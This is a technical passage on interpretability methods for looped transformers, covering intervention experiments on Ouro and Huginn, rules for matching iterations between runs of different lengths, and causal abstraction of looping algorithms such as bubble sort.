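Wang and Reid fitted lenses to Ouro with 2.6 billion parameters, to Huginn at sixteen iterations, and to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer whose 64 layers have separate weights. They used the same 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens for all three models, skipped the first 16 positions in each passage, and kept the models' weights frozen.

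A single lens aimed at the final state did not work for the looped models. In Ouro's first three iterations, it showed mostly punctuation. Wang and Reid therefore fitted a lens to the end of each of Ouro's four iterations, and these showed meaningful words from the second iteration on. They intervened on Huginn using lenses aimed at the ends of iterations 4, 8, 12 and 16.

### Ouro rebuilds what an intervention changes

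In the main experiment, each question depended on an intermediate concept. Wang and Reid swapped that concept for another at every token, in a band of middle layers, and counted how often the answer changed to match the new concept. On a question about a capital city, for instance, replacing France with Italy should change the answer from Paris to Rome. They ran 192 swaps, 48 for each of four kinds of concept.

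| Iterations changed in Ouro | All answers switched | Countries | Months | Animals | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 73 (38%) | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 only | 40 (21%) | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 only | 48 (25%) | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

Changing only iteration 3 in Ouro switched 29% of the answers. In Qwen, which passes through its middle layers once, the swap worked in 42% of trials. Ouro came close to that rate only when the change covered all three iterations.

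The single-iteration changes failed for different reasons at iterations 2 and 4. Wang and Reid tracked each answer's rank among all the words the model could output next. In the failed trials that changed only iteration 2, later iterations undid the change. The new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of iteration 2, then fell to 44 by the end of the run, while the original answer returned to first place. In the failed trials that changed only iteration 4, the change came too late to displace the original answer, which was already in first place when the iteration began. The new answer rose only to rank 11.

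Wang and Reid conclude that a change to Ouro must span every remaining iteration. The totals support this, but the results for countries do not, since changing iteration 2 alone switched almost as many answers as changing all three. They also compared only one iteration with three, so the results do not show whether two would be enough. Strengthening the change did not make up for applying it in fewer iterations, and doubling its strength in all three reduced the success rate to 7%.

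The rebuilding probably occurs because Ouro was trained with its output layer applied to the state after every iteration. Wang and Reid gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear" in iteration 1, and "Italy" from iteration 2. But when they used the averaged Jacobian to carry the state from the middle of iteration 2 to the middle of iteration 3, "Italy" was no longer recoverable, although the model represented it at both points. Their explanation is that each iteration converts its conclusions into a form close to output words, and the next iteration recomputes the concept from that form.

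Wang and Reid got a more complicated result when they removed a concept. For the questions that Ouro had answered correctly, they removed the direction of the concept each question was about. In a second version, they removed the ten word directions that best described each state.

| Where they removed it in Ouro | Correct answers left, one direction | Correct answers left, ten directions |
|---|---|---|
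| Iterations 2, 3 and 4 | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Iteration 2 only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Iteration 4 only | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

Removing an unrelated word's direction changed no answers, and removing ten random directions left 37 of 42 correct. Removing only one direction in iteration 2 had no effect, but removing the wider set there made 36 answers wrong. The table suggests that removals need not cover every iteration, because removing the directions in iteration 4 alone did about as much damage as removing them in all three.

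### Huginn responds only near the end

Each of Huginn's lenses is reliable only in the one or two iterations before its target. Wang and Reid call these iterations a window. They intervened in each of the last three windows separately and in all three together.

| Where they made the change in Huginn | Answers switched by a swap | Correct answers left, one direction removed | Correct answers left, ten directions removed |
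|---|---|---|---|
| All three windows | 25 of 192 | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Last window only | 25 of 192 | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Second-to-last window only | 5 of 192 | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |

Changing the last window alone had essentially the same effect as changing all three, and changing the one before it did almost nothing. The swaps are weak evidence by themselves, because Huginn answered only 28 of the 64 unaltered questions correctly. The removals show the same pattern on questions that Huginn could answer.

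Yet the concepts themselves last much longer than two iterations. On a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lenses detected "Tokyo" from the second or third iteration through the last. Changes made to the answer in early iterations did not last, which is evidence against Huginn storing the answer early and keeping it.

### The re-injected input as a causal path

Huginn's repeated block receives the encoded input e at every iteration as well as the previous state:

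h(t) = F(h(t−1), e)

Geiping and colleagues compare giving the network its input at every iteration to gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate step by step and needs the data at every step. They argue that if the network received the input only at the start, the result would depend too heavily on the loop's starting state.

In the causal graph, e therefore has an edge to every iteration. To change e partway through a run, the analyst needs a separate copy e(t) for each iteration. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) writes the injection as its own step before the repeated block, which is a natural place for e(t).

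Wang and Reid used two interventions on this path to test whether Huginn stores its answer or keeps recomputing it. In the first, they multiplied the injected input by a factor α from some iteration onwards and left the state unchanged. At α = 0.75, the model still gave its original next word on at least seven of eight prompts. At 0.25 or below, it did so on none, even when the change affected only the last four of the sixteen iterations. When they removed the input completely partway through, the correct answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

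This alone does not prove that Huginn recomputes the answer, because a network that had stored it might also break down when part of its usual input disappeared. The second intervention avoids this problem by replacing the injected input with the encoding of another real prompt of the same length that differs by one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, including those where the swap came as late as iteration 12. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one ranked close to first within about four.

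The 30 configurations are not independent, because they reuse three pairs of prompts in both directions and with different starting points. But the result is consistent, and it explains why the earlier changes to Huginn's state faded, since the unaltered input kept restoring the original concept. An analyst who patched only the states could conclude that the early iterations hardly matter and miss the path from the input that maintains the answer.

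### Why the two models differ

Ouro and Huginn differ in several ways, including their size, their training and whether they re-inject the input. Wang and Reid tested one pretrained version of each. They repeated the Ouro experiments on a version with further training in reasoning, where changing all three iterations switched 35% of the answers and changing iteration 2 alone switched 17%. This repetition makes the Ouro result more reliable, but the experiments don't show which feature of the model causes it.

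Comparing matched models with and without input injection could separate these causes, and Huang and colleagues trained such models at 730 million parameters. In models with Huginn's general layout, injection raised the score on a set of varied reasoning tasks by 6.6 points and lowered it on a mathematics test by 3.6. The researchers compared test scores but not the effects of interventions, so nobody has yet shown that injection is what makes changes to the state fade.

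Whether a change to the state fades depends on the network. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, added random noise to a state and measured its size after each later step. In Huginn, the noise shrank to 0.892 of its previous size with each iteration. In another looped model it grew by 5 to 7% per step, and it also grew in two ordinary transformers. Even in Huginn, about 80% of the noise remained after two iterations, so this shrinkage is too slow to explain why changes to concepts disappeared so quickly. Those changes may disappear faster because later iterations restore the particular directions that carry the answer.

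Liang and colleagues found that changing the state at one iteration had a lasting effect in a small looped transformer that receives its input only once. They took the state at one position from the end of an iteration and inserted it at the start of the same iteration, one iteration early. The highest average probability of the next correct entity during the rest of the run fell from 0.777 to 0.040. The network did not recover from this brief change, which damaged the computation rather than redirecting it to another answer.

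### Two frames of comparison

Whether findings about one iteration apply to the others depends on which effect the analyst measures. In the constructed loop at the start of this section, a change to one state always changes the next state by half as much. But it changes the final output by one eighth of its size if made after iteration 1, one quarter after iteration 2 and one half after iteration 3.

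Wang and Reid made both comparisons with the fitted Jacobians. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 when two matrices are the same up to a positive scale factor and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Measured towards Ouro's final output, two firings of the same layer had an average similarity of 0.676, slightly below the 0.711 for all pairs of firings. Similarity depended on how far apart the firings were in the run, not on whether they shared weights.

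They then compared firings at the same distance from the end of their own iteration. Ouro's average similarity was now 0.885, and 0.716 when the distances differed. In Huginn, lenses aimed at iterations 8 and 12 had a similarity of 0.9991, which fell to 0.43 when the comparison was off by one iteration.

A lens fitted to one iteration of Huginn can therefore be used at the others, as long as the distance to the target stays the same. The size of an intervention's effect on the answer can differ between iterations, so the analyst has to measure it separately at each one. Even when the average is nearly identical across iterations, they can process a particular input differently. The same block can advance by one node or by two, depending on the state it receives.

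### Designing the intervention and reading a null result

A network may use its state at an iteration even if changing the state there has no effect. Later iterations may have rebuilt the original content, as in Ouro, or the re-injected input may have restored it, as in Huginn. The change may also have been too narrow or come after the answer had settled. Before concluding that a state is unused, the analyst should repeat the change at the last iteration and at all the remaining ones, try a wider change, and alter the injected input if there is one. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* uses a related method, switching off units in recurrent networks during limited windows of time, and finds effects at particular times that an analysis of the whole run misses.

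An analyst who intervenes at several iterations needs a rule for what to insert each time. In the six-node machine, the source run's nodes after iterations 1 and 2 are 5 and 6. If the analyst inserts the source's current node after each iteration, the base run outputs 6. Inserting 5 both times gives 5, because the second insertion undoes the hop made in iteration 2. Liang and colleagues saw something similar in a network that normally attends to the next relation in a list at each iteration. When they froze the relations' states at one iteration's values, the network's attention stayed on the same relation for the rest of the run.

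Sustained changes are harder to interpret when run lengths vary, because a longer run receives the change more times. In the constructed loop, adding 4 after every iteration raises the output by 6 in a run of two iterations and by 7.5 in a run of four. Adding 4 only after iteration 1 raises the output by 2 in the shorter run but by only 0.5 in the longer one, because the change fades with each later iteration. Short and long runs may therefore differ because of how many times the change was made or how many iterations followed the last one, even if both runs use the state in the same way.

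Wang and Reid always ran Ouro for four iterations and Huginn for sixteen, so their results do not cover networks whose number of iterations depends on the input. If Ouro stopped after iteration 2, no later iteration could undo a change made there, and the same intervention might have a larger effect than in a four-iteration run. The analyst should therefore record how many iterations each intervention covered and how many followed it, and compare effects among runs where both numbers are the same.

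## Matching iterations between a short run and a long one

For an interchange intervention, the analyst has to choose a source iteration as well as a source run. If both runs have four iterations, the analyst will usually copy the value from an iteration of the source run into the same iteration of the other run. If one run has two iterations and the other has four, several choices are reasonable, and they can give different outputs.

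### Five matching rules

With N for the length of the base run and N′ for the length of the source run, a matching rule is a function m that assigns a source iteration m(t) to each base iteration t. An interchange intervention on a variable v is then

M(b)[v(t) ← v(m(t))(s)]

The lengths are those of the untouched runs, because the intervention can change how long the base run lasts. The simplest rules need only these two lengths:

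From the start: m(t) = t

From the end: m(t) = N′ − (N − t)

By fraction completed: m(t) = t · N′ / N, rounded to a whole number

Matching by content pairs each iteration of the base run with the source iteration that has reached the same intermediate result. Matching by convergence counts back from the iteration where each run's answer settles, which may come before the run ends. If the answer settles at iteration τ in the base run and τ′ in the source run, base iteration t is matched to source iteration m(t) = τ′ − (τ − t).

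In the six-node machine, with the two-hop base run and the four-hop source run, replacing only the node after the base run's iteration 1 gives the three outputs found earlier:

| Rule | Source iteration | Inserted node | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| From the end | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| By fraction completed | 2 | 6 | 1 |

An analyst who matches iterations by content has to specify which content. Matching on hops left selects iteration 3 of the source run, while matching on hops already made selects iteration 1. The analyst also has to match on a different quantity from the one being inserted. If both were the current node, the base run's node 2 would be matched to the source run after iteration 4, when it also reaches node 2, and the intervention would replace a 2 with a 2.

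Matching by convergence gives the same pairing here as counting from the end, because each run stops when it reaches its answer. The two differ if the software runs every input for eight iterations and copies the finished state forward. Both runs then have the same length, so the three rules based on length all pair the short run's iteration 1 with the long run's iteration 1, while matching by convergence still pairs it with the long run's iteration 3.

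Some iterations have no counterpart in the other run. If the four-hop run is the base and the analyst changes its node after iteration 3, counting from the start fails because the two-hop run has no third iteration. Counting from the end gives iteration 1 of the two-hop run, and the output is 3. The fraction rule gives iteration 1.5, so the output is 3 if the analyst rounds down and 4 if they round up.

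The matching rule also affects run length when the analyst copies the whole state. If halting is left free, the altered run makes t iterations before the copy and N′ − m(t) after it. In the example, the total is four iterations when counting from the start, three by fraction, and two, the length of the base run, when counting from the end. If the halting rule depends on the state alone, a whole-state copy matched from the end therefore gives the same result whether halting is free or fixed.

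### What a matching rule assumes

All three outputs in the table are correct for the six-node machine, because it stores the node in the same form at every iteration. A trained network may not. Consider two altered machines that give the same answers as the original on every input. One stores v(t) + t, counted around the cycle, and subtracts t whenever it needs the node. The other stores v(t) − r(t), where r(t) is the number of hops left, and adds r(t) back. If the analyst copies the stored number at iteration 1 of the base run, the outputs are:

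| Rule | Predicted output | Machine that stores v | Machine that stores v + t | Machine that stores v − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| By fraction completed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| From the end | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

All three machines keep track of the node, but an analyst who matched iterations by counting from the end would wrongly conclude that the machine storing v + t does not. Counting from the start would lead to the same mistake about the machine storing v − r. A matching rule is therefore a hypothesis about which iterations store a variable in the same form, and an intervention may fail only because that hypothesis is wrong.

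Some networks have a direct way to store values differently at each iteration. The looped networks in *Inside the Loop* add a different learned vector to the state before each iteration, which gives them access to the iteration number t. Three of four copies trained without these vectors also solved the task.

### How programmers match two runs

Software engineers have the same problem when they compare two runs of a program. *Execution Indexing and Its Application in Debugging* describes a method that copies part of the state from a failing run into a passing one and checks whether the passing run then fails. This is essentially an interchange intervention, and according to the paper, it cannot be done robustly without a way to identify corresponding points in the two runs.

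*Efficient Program Execution Indexing* (Xin, Sumner and Zhang, 2008) defines an execution index as a function that gives every point in a run a different label. Points in two runs correspond if they have the same label. The paper's example is a program that reads two pieces of input inside a loop and a third piece after it. To find out whether the loop's condition is connected to a failure, a programmer replays the run but forces the loop to end at once. The first read in the replay is the one after the loop, so it should receive the third piece of input, but counting reads from the start would give it the first piece.

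Xin and colleagues label each point in a run with the loops, branches and function calls that enclose it. The read after the loop then has the same label in both runs, however many times the loop repeats. Inside a loop, though, the label depends on the number of iterations so far. If one run processes the letters "acb" and another processes "ab", the method pairs the second iterations, although one handles "c" and the other "b". The programmer can correct this by adding a value to the label, such as the letter just read, so that the two iterations that handle "b" match.

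A looped transformer has very little control structure. Its layers run in the same order at every iteration, so a label based on structure contains only the iteration number and the position inside the block. Such labels can match iterations only by counting from the start, and any other rule requires information about what the network has computed. Xin and colleagues report a similar failure on table-driven parsers, whose behavior depends more on the flow of data than on the program's branches. Even with values added by the programmer, their method could not match two runs on very similar inputs.

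Matching the iterations may not be enough. Sumner and Zhang argue in *Memory Indexing* that the analyst must align locations in memory as well as points in time. A pointer, which stores the address of another value, can refer to the wrong thing when copied into another run. In a transformer, the corresponding locations are token positions. In *Inside the Loop*, patching only the position just before the answer changed the first digit, but the second digit of a two-digit answer changed to the source run's in fewer than a tenth of cases. The paper therefore patches two positions.

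A state could also work like a pointer, storing the location of the next edge in the prompt instead of the node the network had reached. The state would then refer to the wrong edge when copied into a prompt that lists its edges in a different order. This might explain why patches between different permutations mostly failed in these networks, but the experiment did not test it.

The matching problem also arises in probabilistic programs, which make random choices as they run. *Automating Involutive MCMC using Probabilistic and Differentiable Programming* (2020) treats a run as a dictionary that stores the value of each random choice under a unique address. The number of choices isn't fixed. Wingate, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2011), in *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages Via Transformational Compilation*, name each choice by its position in the run and store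 its value in a database under that name. When the program runs again after a change, it can look up the old values by name.

The naming scheme therefore determines which values carry over. Suppose each hop in the six-node machine used a random number, and the analyst changed the hop count from two to four. If the random numbers are named by iteration, the first two hops of the longer run reuse the old numbers. If they are named by the number of hops left, the last two hops reuse them. The shared random numbers U(t) suggested earlier for PonderNet are named by iteration, so they match the runs from the start.

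*Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (2026) includes two kinds of loop. One draws a number n and counts from 1 to n. The other draws a set of names and runs once for each name. Removing an iteration from the middle of the numbered loop renumbers every later iteration, but removing one from the other loop leaves the remaining names unchanged.

### Training can set the pace

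Counting from the start makes most sense if each iteration does the same amount of work in every run. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found small looped transformers that do this. Each input was a list of n operations, such as permutations of four objects. At every position, the network had to give the combined result of all the operations up to that point.

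The networks solved the positions in order, at a steady pace of v positions per iteration. The pace stayed about the same for lists of different lengths, and the training budget determined it:

v ≈ n / T

where T is the number of iterations that training allowed for a list of length n. For permutations of four objects, the median pace was 0.51 positions per iteration when T was 2n, 1.00 when T was n, 2.00 when it was n/2 and 4.00 when it was n/4. Across 23 models, the pace grew almost exactly in proportion to n/T.

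Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping after n/v iterations, rounded up, which makes the run length depend on the input. With v = 2, a list of 8 operations then takes four iterations and a list of 16 takes eight. After iteration 2 of the short run, the network has solved four positions and has four left. The possible partners in the long run are:

| Rule | Iteration of the long run | Positions solved | Positions left |
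|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| By fraction completed | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| From the end | 6 | 12 | 4 |

Each rule matches the two runs on a different quantity, so the choice of rule depends on the variable being exchanged. To exchange the result of the first four operations just as the network finishes computing it, the analyst should count iterations from the start. A source iteration that is too early would supply an unfinished result, but a later one may still work because each position keeps its own result. Timing matters more in the six-node machine, which overwrites its node at every hop, so a late source iteration can supply the wrong node.

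Even if the pace is constant within one network, it can differ in other networks, including later versions of the same one. When Zhang and colleagues took networks with a pace of 1.0 and trained them further on a tighter budget, the pace rose to 2.0 on one task and 2.4 on another. Iteration 4 of the original would correspond to iteration 2 of a retrained network with a pace of 2.0. It is safer to measure the pace than to calculate it from the training budget, which is not a perfect guide. On parity, where the operations are especially simple, networks never went slower than about 1 to 1.5 positions per iteration, however many iterations training allowed.

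A small error in the pace also matters in long runs. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* tested networks that determine the parity of n bits and should have the answer after n iterations. In one trained copy, the best iteration for reading the answer moved earlier relative to n by 0.96 iterations for every 100 extra bits, or about four iterations between 41 and 490 bits. In two other copies, it moved later.

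### When iterations do different amounts of work

Matching iterations by counting from the start is harder to justify when the pace changes during a run. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* describes a network that advanced mainly one node at a time on some inputs and mainly two on others. Another of its networks had six iterations for eight hops and progressed irregularly.

The training objective can make the pace more regular. The same researchers fine-tuned Ouro to repeatedly delete the leftmost pair of neighboring antonyms from a list and to name the pair deleted at a requested step. A model trained on the correct deletion at every iteration predicted one deletion per iteration. A model trained only on the requested answer after the fourth iteration already had 255 of 256 answers right by the third. Counting iterations is therefore a reasonable way to count deletions in the first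 model but not in the second.

Matching iterations by content does not require a regular pace, but matching on the current node alone may not be enough. In the steering experiment described earlier, a trained linear layer made the same frozen block advance by either one hop or two, so a state also influences how far the next iteration goes. Copying the attention patterns of a two-hop iteration into a one-hop iteration raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying a whole state from an iteration that is about to make two hops may therefore change both the node and the size of the next step.

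States that appear to hold the right node can still differ in ways that affect later hops. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* applied the layer for two hops after iteration 6, and it succeeded in 98.2% of cases. When the network first made one extra hop under the control of the other layer, the combination reached the correct node in only 65.3% of cases, although the extra hop itself nearly always succeeded.

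To match iterations by content, the analyst needs a way to read it. *Inside the Loop* used probes, which are small linear classifiers trained to identify a node from the state. A node counted as readable if the probe's accuracy was at least 0.5 higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The networks had different numbers of iterations available to follow a permutation for eight hops.

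| Layers in the block | Iterations | How the walk progressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per iteration in two of three copies, finished by iteration 12 |
| 4 | 8 | About one hop per iteration, but two iterations for the first hop and later two hops in one |
| 8 | 4 | Several hops in some iterations |

Results from these networks partly support matching iterations by fraction of the run. The researchers also stopped each network early and applied its own output layers. In one copy of the eight-iteration network, the output was the fourth node after iteration 4 and the sixth after iteration 6. In one copy of the four-iteration network, the same nodes were the most visible after iterations 2 and 3, which are the same fractions of the run. But in a copy of the sixteen-iteration network, the output was the sixth node after iteration 8, not 12, because the network finished early and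 did not use the remaining iterations.

That comparison is between networks trained with different budgets. Within a single network, the fraction rule is harder to justify, because a network that tests after each iteration whether to stop may not encode at iteration 1 how long its run will be. The six-node machine does encode this, since the hop count is part of its starting state.

Trained copies of the same network also differ. Four copies of the eight-iteration network all answered four-hop questions perfectly, but the final node first became readable at iteration 4 in one copy, iteration 5 in two and iteration 7 in the last. An analyst who transferred a pairing from one copy to another could be off by three iterations.

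Probe results can also be ambiguous. A node remained readable for about two iterations after its peak, so a probe might find the same node in three consecutive states. The network's output layers track the walk more precisely, because they gave almost no probability to nodes it had already passed, but they showed the walk hop by hop in only one copy for each number of iterations. One copy of the sixteen-iteration network answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, but its second to seventh nodes never became readable, so probes give the analyst almost nothing to match in that copy.

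The patching results in *Inside the Loop* confirm that the states carry the walk forward. The base and source prompts both had six hops and the same permutation, but different start nodes. The researchers copied the source's states at two positions into the base run. In two copies of the network, every answer matched the source's once the patch came after iteration 2. In a third, this happened only once the patch came after iteration 6, presumably because other positions still influenced the answer until then. But because both runs had the same length, matching iterations from the start, from the end or by fraction would give the same pairs, so the experiment cannot show which rule would work between a four-hop question and an eight-hop one.

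### Matching runs that settle

Some networks improve an estimate until it stops changing, and for these it can make sense to match backwards. Take a constructed loop

h(t) = ½ · h(t−1) + 4

that stops once an iteration changes the state by no more than 1. Starting from 0, its states are 4, 6 and 7, and it stops. Starting from −24, they are −8, 0, 4, 6 and 7. The long run is the short run with two extra iterations at the beginning. Counting from the end pairs identical states, whereas counting from the start pairs 4 with −8.

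In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models settle in this way. They ran four looped language models on 256 mathematics questions and measured how far each layer's state was from its state at iteration 128. Huginn and two other models settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

In the models that settled, each layer approached its own state, so the block went through the same cycle at every iteration. Layer 2's state at iteration 20 is then nearly the same as its state at iteration 30, but it can differ from layer 3's state at iteration 20. The two runs must therefore be matched at the same layer of the block, as in the earlier comparison of fitted Jacobians, even when the iteration number no longer matters.

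Once a state has settled, another iteration returns the same state. If that happens by iteration 20, patches from iterations 20 and 30 have the same effect, and every matching rule appears to work. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem in 64 small networks that all solved their task at the training lengths. On longer inputs, the networks solved anywhere from none to all of the examples. The researchers then skipped single iterations in the 50 networks that had solved enough examples, and no correct answer changed, so the test did not distinguish networks that generalized well from those that did not.

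Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the convergence time, the first iteration after which the decoded answer at a position no longer changes. Pairs of iterations before that point can distinguish the rules, but later pairs mostly cannot.

The analyst also has to check that the network settles, since some networks get worse with more iterations. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a small looped language model that differed in a factor ρ, which multiplies the state carried from one iteration to the next. Training used eight iterations on average and never more than sixteen. With ρ = 0.25, the attention patterns up to iteration 128 stayed close to those at iteration 16. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the attention patterns drifted, and the prediction error rose when the model ran beyond its trained depth. Iteration 40 of an unstable model like this one may not correspond to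 any iteration in a run of normal length.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same kind of decline in some of their networks. On lists of 32 permutations, one group of these networks had an accuracy of 0.97 after 16 iterations but only 0.78 after 48. On a different task, accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.05 over the same range.

Even in a stable model, the convergence point depends on what the analyst measures. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) studied cases where a model's answer already matches its final one but the scores of the possible answers are still changing. They ran Huginn for 32 iterations, checked it every eight, and compared two criteria: that the current answer matched the final one, and that its lead exceeded any later change in the differences between scores. On average, the model met the first criterion about 7 iterations before the second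 on a set of science questions, and about 10 before it on MMLU. Matching iterations by answer can therefore give substantially different pairs from matching them by scores.

### Choosing a rule and recognizing a wrong one

The evidence does not favor one rule for all networks. Each has conditions under which it makes sense and a typical way of failing.

| Rule | Reasonable when | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
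| From the start | Each iteration does the same amount of work in every run | The mismatch grows as the runs get longer |
| From the end | The state depends on the work remaining, or the runs settle in the same way | Copying a whole state changes the run length |
| By fraction completed | The network spreads its work over a length it knows in advance | The result depends on how the analyst rounds |
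| By content | The analyst can read one quantity and insert another | Several iterations match, or none do |
| By convergence | The answer settles and then stays the same | All the source iterations work equally well |

To compare the rules, the analyst can try every pairing, inserting the value from each source iteration u at each base iteration t and recording where the output matches the prediction. If the successful pairs lie along u = t, the results support counting from the start. If they lie along u = t + N′ − N, the results support counting from the end, and if they lie along a line with slope N′/N, the results support the fraction rule. In a network like the original six-node machine, every pair succeeds because the node has the same form at every iteration. In a network that has settled, success may be limited to pairs of late iterations.

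The grid needs pairs of runs with different lengths, preferably in several combinations. It should also include earlier iterations of the base run, because at the last iteration, counting from the end and matching by fraction give the same source iteration.

The analyst should choose the pairing rule on one set of inputs and test it on another. In the six-node example, pairing the base run's iteration 1 with each of the five possible source iterations gives outputs of 5, 6, 1, 2 and 3, so an analyst who picked the source iteration after seeing the output could account for five of the six nodes. When scoring the proposed algorithm, the analyst must also use the same pairing as in the network.

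If no pairing works, the network may lack the variable, or it may have repaired the change. Zhang and colleagues copied solved positions from one run into another, at the same positions and the same iteration. One network kept at least 97% of the copied results, while another kept 2% and returned to its own answers at 99% of positions. The pairing was equally good in both cases. To distinguish a repair from a bad match, the analyst can read the altered position immediately after the patch and again one iteration later. If the inserted result is readable at first but is then replaced by the base run's own result, the network has probably repaired the change.

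## Testing whether the network follows a proposed looping algorithm

To test a proposed algorithm, the analyst changes something inside the network, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compares the results. The theory of causal abstraction defines when two changes correspond and when two results match. Its definitions also apply to loops, but the analyst then has to make choices about halting and step counts that do not arise for a network of fixed depth.

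### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define when two causal models describe the same system at different levels of detail. Here the low-level model L is the network and the high-level model H is the algorithm. Two maps connect them. The map τ translates a complete setting of the network, which gives every variable a value, into a complete setting of the algorithm. The map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

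τ(L[i]) = H[ω(i)]

L[i] is the setting that results from intervention i on the network, where i includes the choice of input. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) draws the equation as a diagram with two routes to the same result. The analyst can run the altered network and translate the resulting setting, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm under it.

The map ω must also meet two conditions. First, every intervention allowed on the algorithm must be the translation of at least one network intervention. Second, if one network intervention includes another, for example by setting the same variable and one more, its translation must include the other's translation.

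Rubenstein and colleagues use cholesterol to illustrate a failure. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments contradicted one another. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types with opposite effects, so two diets could raise the total equally and have opposite results. If ω maps both diets to the same intervention on the total, the equation fails for at least one of them. Adding up changes across iterations can cause the same problem. In the constructed loop that halves its state, an early addition changes the output less than a late one of the same size, so a high-level model with one variable for the total amount added could not predict both effects.

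### Constructive abstraction

A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation that also links each variable of the algorithm to a particular part of the network. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues use, each algorithm variable X has its own group of network variables, Π(X). These groups cannot overlap or be empty, and one further group holds the network variables not assigned to any algorithm variable. A function π(X) computes the value of X from the values in its group. Together these functions make up τ and determine ω. An intervention on the network has a translation under ω only if τ maps the network settings compatible with it onto exactly the algorithm settings compatible with some intervention on the algorithm.

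Analysts rarely write down π for the intermediate variables. Instead, they run both models on the same inputs and pair the values. If the group for X has the value z on some input, π(X) translates z into the value that X has in the algorithm on that input. This works only if z is paired with the same value of X on every input where it occurs.

With loops, the filler for unused iterations can break this rule. Suppose the network is the copying version of the six-node machine, and the algorithm is the version that fills unused iterations with ⊥. On the input (1, 2), the network stops at node 3 after two iterations and copies it forward, so after iteration 3 the network has 3 and the algorithm has ⊥. On the input (6, 3), both reach node 3 in the third iteration. The network's 3 would have to translate into both ⊥ and 3, so the alignment fails even though the two models give the same answer on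 every input. Using the network's filler in the algorithm solves the problem.

### Halting in both models

When both models loop, the alignment has to cover every iteration that either can reach, including those reached only in an altered run. The variables that control halting need groups as well. If the analyst leaves the hop count in the ignored group, the algorithm has no variable for it and cannot predict the effect of changing it.

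The map ω must also specify whether halting is free. In the six-node machine, changing the hop count affects the output only when halting is free. If the analyst leaves halting free in the network but fixes the length in the algorithm, the machine fails to match an exact copy of itself. Fixing the length is a second intervention, in addition to changing the hop count, so ω should translate it into a second intervention on the algorithm.

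For the same reason, ω needs to distinguish a change at one iteration from a change that lasts. In Wang and Reid's Ouro experiments, swapping a concept in one iteration switched fewer answers than swapping it in all the remaining ones. If an algorithm has only a single variable for the concept, both experiments must correspond to the same intervention.

Some altered runs, such as a six-node run with −1 hops left, never end and so have no final output to translate. Geiger and colleagues count the equation as false when τ is undefined, but they also allow an undefined result to translate into a special value, ⊥. If the algorithm correctly predicts that a run will not end, it fails the test under the first convention and passes under the second.

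### Bubble sort with and without its passes

Geiger and colleagues use bubble sort as a worked example of abstracting a loop. One pass compares the first two elements of a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, then does the same with the second and third, and so on to the end. The algorithm repeats these passes until the list needs no more swaps, so the number of passes depends on the list.

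Let x(i, p) be the element at position i after p passes. Two more variables for each position and pass hold the element that the pass is carrying along and the result of the next comparison. The model has infinitely many positions and passes. It puts ⊥ in the positions beyond the end of the list, but it has no ⊥ for unnecessary passes, which simply repeat the sorted list. It therefore treats extra iterations like the copying version of the six-node machine. For the list 3, 2, 1, the elements are:

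| Passes completed | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | ⊥ |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | ⊥ |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ⊥ |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ⊥ |

The first simplification removes the comparisons and the carried elements. Each element then depends directly on the list before the pass. For every position except the last in the list,

x(i, p) = min(x(i+1, p−1), max(x(1, p−1), …, x(i, p−1)))

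and the last position receives the largest element. (The recursive formula in the paper reduces to the smaller of two neighbors, which gives the wrong second element for the list 3, 1, 2.) This version can still answer questions about any pass, but not about what happens within one.

The second simplification merges all the passes into one variable per position. Each variable holds the full sequence of elements at its position: (2, 1, 1, …) for position 1, (1, 2, 2, …) for position 2 and (3, 3, 3, …) for position 3. The element at position 1 after two passes depends on the element at position 2 after one pass, and the element at position 2 after two passes depends on the element at position 1 after one pass. The merged variables therefore affect each other, so the graph again contains the cycle that unrolling the loop had removed.

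The third simplification keeps only the value each history settles on. The model now has the variables 1, 2 and 3, and its mechanisms map an unsorted list to a sorted one.

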